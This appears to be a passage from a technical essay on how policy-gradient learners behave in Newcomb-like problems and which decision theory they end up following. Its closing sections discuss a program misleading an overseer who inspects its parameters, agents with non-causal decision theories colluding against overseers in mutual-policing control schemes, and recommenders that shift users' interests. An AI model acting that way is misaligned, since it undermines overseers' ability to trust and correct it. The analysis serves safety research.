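The extra term has the same form as the credit for a copy's action in Newcomb's problem: the learner multiplies its return or advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of something another party did. In Newcomb's problem, that gradient is exact because the copy's probabilities come from the agent's own policy. The accuracy of LOQA's gradient depends on its assumption about how the opponent chooses, and the gradient would mislead an agent whose opponent defects regardless of the consequences. In tests, LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, a grid task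 with a similar conflict of interests, LOQA agents averaged about 0.3 against each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators.

Hutter combined reading and learning in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each agent can predict how the other will act against it and respond to the prediction. To stop the two from predicting each other forever, each must act independently of its prediction at least 0.1% of the time. A policy consists of four probabilities: how often the agent relies on a prediction, how often it cooperates when it does not, how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperates after predicting defection.

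The payoffs are 30 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, and 40 and 0 when one agent defects against a cooperator. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its opponent with probability p′, the agent's expected payoff is

10 − 10p + 30p′.

This has the same structure as the expected return in Newcomb's problem. Cooperation is worthwhile if p′ rises by more than a third as much as p does.

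Hutter ran 100 experiments of 1,000 steps each. Ordinary gradient learners, which he calls naive, ended up defecting. With LOLA, the higher-scoring agent in each pair averaged 29.2 and the other 28.7, close to the 30 that full cooperation would give.

Score-function bias does not explain the naive learners' failure, because they did not use sampled actions. Hutter derived an exact formula for each agent's probability of cooperating, including the whole chain of mutual predictions, and differentiated the expected payoff by computer. The gradients therefore included the opponent's response to the agent's current parameters and omitted only the opponent's learning.

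At the start of training, all four probabilities were close to one half. An agent that is equally likely to cooperate whether it predicts cooperation or defection gives its opponent no reason to cooperate, so the exact gradient points towards defection. LOLA learners also take into account that rewarding cooperation will lead the opponent to cooperate more in future.

Hutter also started naive learners near a policy that reciprocates. They relied on predictions 95% of the time, and cooperated 95% of the time after predicting cooperation but 5% after predicting defection. They cooperated with each other at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that reciprocates, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids occasional rounds of retaliation. As each agent relied less on its predictions, the other had less to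 lose by defecting. LOLA learners with the same starting point kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps.

A score-function learner that made no predictions of its own would do worse still against this reciprocating policy, even if the opponent's parameters were frozen. Each unit of extra cooperation by the learner would raise the opponent's cooperation by 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the true slope of the learner's payoff in p would be 30 × 0.855 − 10 = 15.65. But the two actions are independent draws given the parameters, so the learner would estimate a slope of −10 and learn to defect.

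## Which decision theory the learner follows

Which decision theory describes a score-function learner depends on what its sampled actions reveal about the prediction. If the predictor reads only the learner's policy parameters, the learner comes to take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. The same algorithm can learn to take only one box, as evidential decision theory recommends, when the prediction depends on the sampled action.

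### Conditioning and intervening

Causal decision theory evaluates an action a by E[G | do(a)], where G is the return and do(a) denotes an intervention. This is the average return that would follow if an outsider imposed a on the agent without changing anything that a does not cause. Evidential decision theory evaluates a by the ordinary conditional average E[G | a], the average return given that the agent has taken a. This average reflects what the action is evidence of as well as what it causes.

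The argument that a score-function learner is causal has three steps:

1. The estimator compares the average returns from different actions in episodes played at a fixed θ.
2. At a fixed θ, the random number that selects the action is independent of the prediction.
3. The average return when the agent happens to draw an action is therefore the same as if someone had imposed that action, so E[G | a, θ] = E[G | do(a), θ].

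The second step relies on the same logic as a randomised trial. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that one could measure the causal value of each action by randomly assigning actions to similar agents and recording their payoffs. The trial works only if the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. An agent that selects its actions with fresh random numbers in effect runs such a trial on itself, but a predictor that shares the agent's random seed knows the assignments in advance.

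The table applies both formulas to the running example at p = 0.8. Imposing an action does not change the forecast, so the box is full 80% of the time whichever action the outsider imposes.

| Predictor | One-boxing, drawn | Two-boxing, drawn | One-boxing, imposed | Two-boxing, imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads θ, or runs a copy with fresh random numbers | 8 | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Always forecasts the sampled action, or always shares the seed | 10 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

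The learner always uses the averages for drawn actions, so its formula is the evidential one with θ held fixed. In the first row, these averages equal the averages for imposed actions, so the learner behaves as causal decision theory recommends. In the second row, the two sets of averages differ, and the learner learns to one-box although causal decision theory still recommends two-boxing.

The learner would get the same data if someone filled the box after the choice. One-boxing would then cause the box to be full, so causal decision theory would recommend it too. Calling the learner's behaviour evidential is therefore a claim about the environment's causal structure, which the learner does not represent.

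### Evidence about one's own policy

An evidential decision theorist might one-box even when the predictor reads only the parameters. In the analysis by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent's action is evidence about the rule it follows, and the rule is evidence about the prediction. This can give the agent a reason to one-box if it is unsure what its own rule is.

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to have a policy with p = 0.95 or one with p = 0.05. If it one-boxes, it should be 95% confident that it has the first policy, so the box is full with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 and the expected return is 9.05. If it two-boxes, the same reasoning gives a probability of 0.095 and an expected return of 5.95, even though two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing under either policy.

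A score-function learner compares actions at a single θ, and once θ is fixed, the action gives no further evidence about the box. The argument that the learner is causal depends on both points, because a learner that combined records from different policies could favour one-boxing even if, under each policy, every action was drawn independently of the prediction.

Krueger and colleagues observed something similar in the game where an agent plays against its own previous action. After rescaling, this game has the same payoffs as the running example. Their Q-learner counted only immediate rewards. It took a random action one time in ten and otherwise the action with the higher estimated value. Defection always gives a higher immediate reward, but in three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

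They again point to the correlation between the current action and the previous one. If the learner alternates between periods of mostly cooperating and mostly defecting, its estimates mix data from both, much as the uncertain agent's calculation mixes two policies. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, because a learner that keeps switching has not settled.

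### Does every learner one-box?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, made a much broader claim in a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum. Finnveden (2019) had begun the discussion by arguing, in *Formalising decision theory is hard*, that knowing the right answers to problems such as Newcomb's is only the beginning of a theory of decision-making. Kosoy replied that one cannot separate the problem of choosing an action from that of learning about the world, and that any reinforcement learning algorithm would come to one-box if it faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". The agent would learn a model in which taking one box causes the money to appear.

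Finnveden answered that learners without a model of the environment adopt the evidential policy in most or all situations. Kosoy responded that reinforcement learning is causal in the sense that its models treat actions as causes of later observations but as having no causes themselves. These descriptions are compatible when the forecast depends on the sampled action. The learner's model is causal in form, but it treats whatever regularities appear in the data as causal, including the correlation between one-boxing and a full box.

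The claim about "any" algorithm is too strong, however, because a score-function learner comes to two-box if the predictor reads only its parameters.

Later in the same discussion, Kosoy wrote that an agent would learn to one-box with a weak predictor that learned from the agent's past choices, but to two-box with one that ignored those choices and analysed the agent's source code. Kosoy called a predictor that responds to the probability of each choice a harder case, because the agent can hardly discover from experience that the predictor works this way.

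Even when the predictor learns from past choices, the agent learns to one-box only if it gives enough weight to future rewards. The basic REINFORCE learners of Krueger and colleagues did not give them enough weight.

### When an overseer assigns the reward

So far, the reward has been the payout itself. In many applications, an overseer, which can be a person or another program, decides how much reward to give and may do so without seeing the outcome. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise the score it receives from such an overseer. The overseer sets the score to reflect the expected value of the outcome, which it can calculate causally or evidentially. The agent uses its own decision theory to choose the action with the highest expected score.

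Oesterheld proves that the agent's decision theory determines the choice if the overseer bases the score on the observed outcome, while the overseer's decision theory determines it if the overseer sees only the action. He leaves open which theory describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms, but we can apply his distinction to the score-function learner.

Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and nobody sees the contents of the boxes. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing 9 and two-boxing 6. A causal overseer who thinks the box is full with probability q scores them 10q and 10q + 5. If q does not vary with θ, the score for each action is fixed, and the omitted term is zero. The learner then adopts whichever action the overseer's theory favours.

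An overseer who reads θ as well as the action could lose this control. If the overseer knows that the predictor fills the box with probability p, the average return given the action and θ is 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing. The learner would then two-box even though the overseer used the evidential formula, because once θ is known, the action gives no further evidence about whether the box is full.

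Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the learner to follow the overseer's decision theory should have the overseer assign the reward before observing the effects of the learner's action. This makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning.

### An agent that might be the simulation

Some philosophers argue that even a causal decision theorist should one-box if the predictor works by simulating the agent. The simulated agent faces what looks like the same choice, so an agent in Newcomb's problem cannot be sure whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

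Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this argument extends. In the running example, an agent that gives equal credence to being real and being simulated calculates the causal advantage of one-boxing as

½ × 10 − ½ × 5 = 2.5.

One-boxing gains 10 if the agent is the simulation and loses 5 if it is real, an average gain of 2.5 per decision. Each episode has two decisions, one by the agent and one by its copy, so multiplying 2.5 by 2 gives 5, the true slope of the expected return in p.

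This calculation has the same structure as crediting the copy's action in the gradient estimate. The score of the copy's action contributes the gain of 10, and the score of the agent's own action contributes the loss of 5. The ordinary estimator includes only the second term, so it corresponds to a causal decision theorist who is certain of being the real agent. The learner can add the omitted term and still reason causally, since it only has to include the consequences of the copy's choice.

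The correspondence depends on how the agent divides its credence. Suppose the predictor runs a copy in half of the episodes and tosses a coin in the rest, so that one-boxing and two-boxing are equally good policies. There is then an average of one real decision and half a simulated decision per episode. A rule called generalised thirding gives each possible position a credence proportional to how often it is expected to occur, so the agent has a credence of 1/3 in being simulated. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

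1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 5 = 0,

which agrees with the true slope. A rival rule, halfing, keeps the credence that the predictor ran a copy at 1/2 and divides it equally between the agent and the copy. The agent then has a credence of only 1/4 in being simulated, and the calculated advantage is −1.25. A halfer would two-box even if the predictor ran copies slightly more often, when one-boxing would be the better policy.

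Generalised thirding also works for a predictor that takes a majority vote of three copies. The agent has a credence of 3/4 in being one of the copies, but a copy's choice changes the outcome only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 10 − 1/4 × 5 = 15p(1 − p) − 1.25.

Each episode has four decisions, so we multiply by 4 and get 60p(1 − p) − 5, the slope of the expected return with three copies.

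The match holds in general. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves this for games in which a player may face the same decision several times without remembering it, as the agent and its copies effectively do. In these games, a policy is acceptable to a causal decision theorist who uses generalised thirding exactly when it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, meaning that no small permitted change in the policy raises its expected return to first order. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) adds that gradient-based optimisation finds an approximately acceptable policy in a reasonable number of steps. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) defines the causal value of a one-time deviation directly from the gradient of the expected return.

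The best policy is acceptable, but bad policies can be too. In Cooper and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against a twin whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. The acceptable policies include cooperating 88% of the time, which is the best policy, always defecting, which is slightly worse, and cooperating 36% of the time, which has the lowest expected return of any policy. Following the full gradient has the same limitation.

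A predictor that calculates p directly may not run any simulation that the agent could itself be. Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to such cases by treating the predictor's response to small policy changes as if it came from simulations, which works whenever the response is differentiable. The mathematics is the same, but the argument is less convincing as a description of the agent's situation, because the agent has to identify with a process that may not resemble a copy of it.

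If the response is discontinuous, no rule for assigning credence that meets two modest conditions always makes the best policy acceptable. The conditions are that the rule allows the agent to think it may be any exact copy that might exist, and that it gives no credence to situations that cannot occur. The full gradient has a similar problem with a predictor that applies a threshold to p.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

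Kosoy suggested in the forum discussion that agents could handle difficult predictors by using incomplete models, which describe some features of the environment and leave others unspecified. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped develop, takes this approach. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments, need not assign a probability to each, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return.

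Aryal and colleagues simulated a small version of this kind of agent, and it one-boxed whenever the predictor was accurate enough. They report that the same approach succeeded in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so these results do not show that it can learn how a predictor works. Worst-case reasoning also played no part in Newcomb's problem, because the agent considered only one possible environment. An ordinary expected-value maximiser with the same information could have done just as well.

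Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms classical decision theories in Newcomb's problem, but they did not run a causal or evidential agent for comparison. They instead argue that a causal agent would two-box, and that an evidential agent would one-box, as theirs does, but without modelling the causal structure correctly.

The classical learners in the experiments were Bayesian agents. They faced only bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. One agent always chose the option that currently looked best, while another used Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis. In the main comparison, the option that gave rewards more often could also cause a catastrophic loss of 1,000.

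When nearly all environments contained this danger but the Bayesian agents started almost certain that theirs was safe, about 65% of their runs ended in catastrophe, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. With an accurate starting belief, the greedy Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. In mostly safe environments, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median loss of 39.6 relative to the best choice, compared with 0.4 for the greedy agent. These experiments test whether an agent can cope with a wrong starting belief, not whether it can cope with a predictor, and they include no policy-gradient learner.

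### How the trained policy reasons

A training rule that favours the choices of causal decision theory may produce a policy that does not reason causally. In the running example, the policy is a single number and does no reasoning. A language model can reason before choosing, but the training signal depends on which outputs earn reward, and many lines of reasoning can lead to the same output.

A model that learns to two-box while a predictor reads its parameters might have learned to ignore whatever its action does not cause, to take as many boxes as possible, or to distrust anyone who claims to predict it. These three rules would earn the same reward in training, but they could lead the model to different choices in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself.

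One-boxing reveals even less about the underlying theory. MacDermott and colleagues compare six decision theories, and all of them except ordinary causal decision theory recommend one-boxing in the standard problem. They differ in other problems:

| Theory | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Evidential | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
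| Updateless causal | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

An updateless theory selects a whole policy as if the agent had not yet observed anything. The other two theories are versions of functional decision theory, which treats the agent as choosing the output of every copy of its decision procedure. These two make the same choices as the evidential theories in all three problems, so choices in these problems cannot distinguish them from the evidential theories.

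MacDermott and colleagues propose estimating a policy's value under updateless causal decision theory with a trial that randomly assigns whole decision rules instead of actions. A learner that compares the returns of complete policies runs this kind of trial. It can therefore learn to one-box even when the boxes are transparent, whereas a score-function learner facing a predictor that reads its parameters learns to two-box in that case. But the resulting policy might be only a habit of one-boxing, without a general preference for the choices of an updateless theory.

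### Whether the omission is a fault

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the two-boxers' reply that winning less does not make a choice irrational, and he applies it even when the boxes are transparent. On this view, a learner that two-boxes has learned to choose correctly.

This defends the action but not the gradient estimate. The learner is supposed to maximise J(θ), and the estimator gets the slope of J(θ) wrong whether or not two-boxing is rational. A causal decision theorist can accept both points. Whether they would want to train the program to one-box depends on whether the training happens early enough to affect the prediction. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that bases its forecast on a person's genes, which a commitment made later in life cannot affect.

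A more practical defence of the omission is that designers may not want a learner to influence its predictor. Suppose an overseer inspects a program's parameters and gives the program more freedom if they look safe. The omitted term then includes a reward for looking safe, which the program could earn by misleading the overseer. The score-function estimator does not directly reward looking safe.

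Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it would not. They argue that hiding an incentive can be useful because it is often impossible to list every undesirable way of earning reward. In their view, the performance measure specifies what the learner should achieve, and the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how it does so.

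MacDermott and colleagues describe another case in which causal behaviour might be safer. Some proposals for controlling powerful AI systems have several agents police one another, and rely on each having a reason to act against the others. Agents that follow a non-causal decision theory might instead collude against their overseers. A learner that always defects against its copies would therefore help the overseers here, even though such defection is a disadvantage in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

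The protection is limited because the estimator hides only influence that bypasses the sampled actions. If the overseer watches what the program does instead of reading its parameters, the estimator fully rewards actions that mislead the overseer. Hiding an incentive to do something also does not create an incentive against doing it. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident.

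Other parts of the training process can restore the incentive. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose choices affected users' interests and how often they returned. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which selects the stronger learners. The population-based version predicted clicks more accurately but also changed users' interests more, and faster. Moving learners between copies of the environment, which had suppressed the effect in simpler tests, did not work well here.

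Selection can have the same effect in Newcomb's problem because it compares whole policies. If two learners have drifted to p = 0.2 and p = 0.1, their expected returns are 6 and 5.5. An engineer who keeps the learner with the higher return favours one-boxing, even though every gradient step pushed both learners towards two-boxing.
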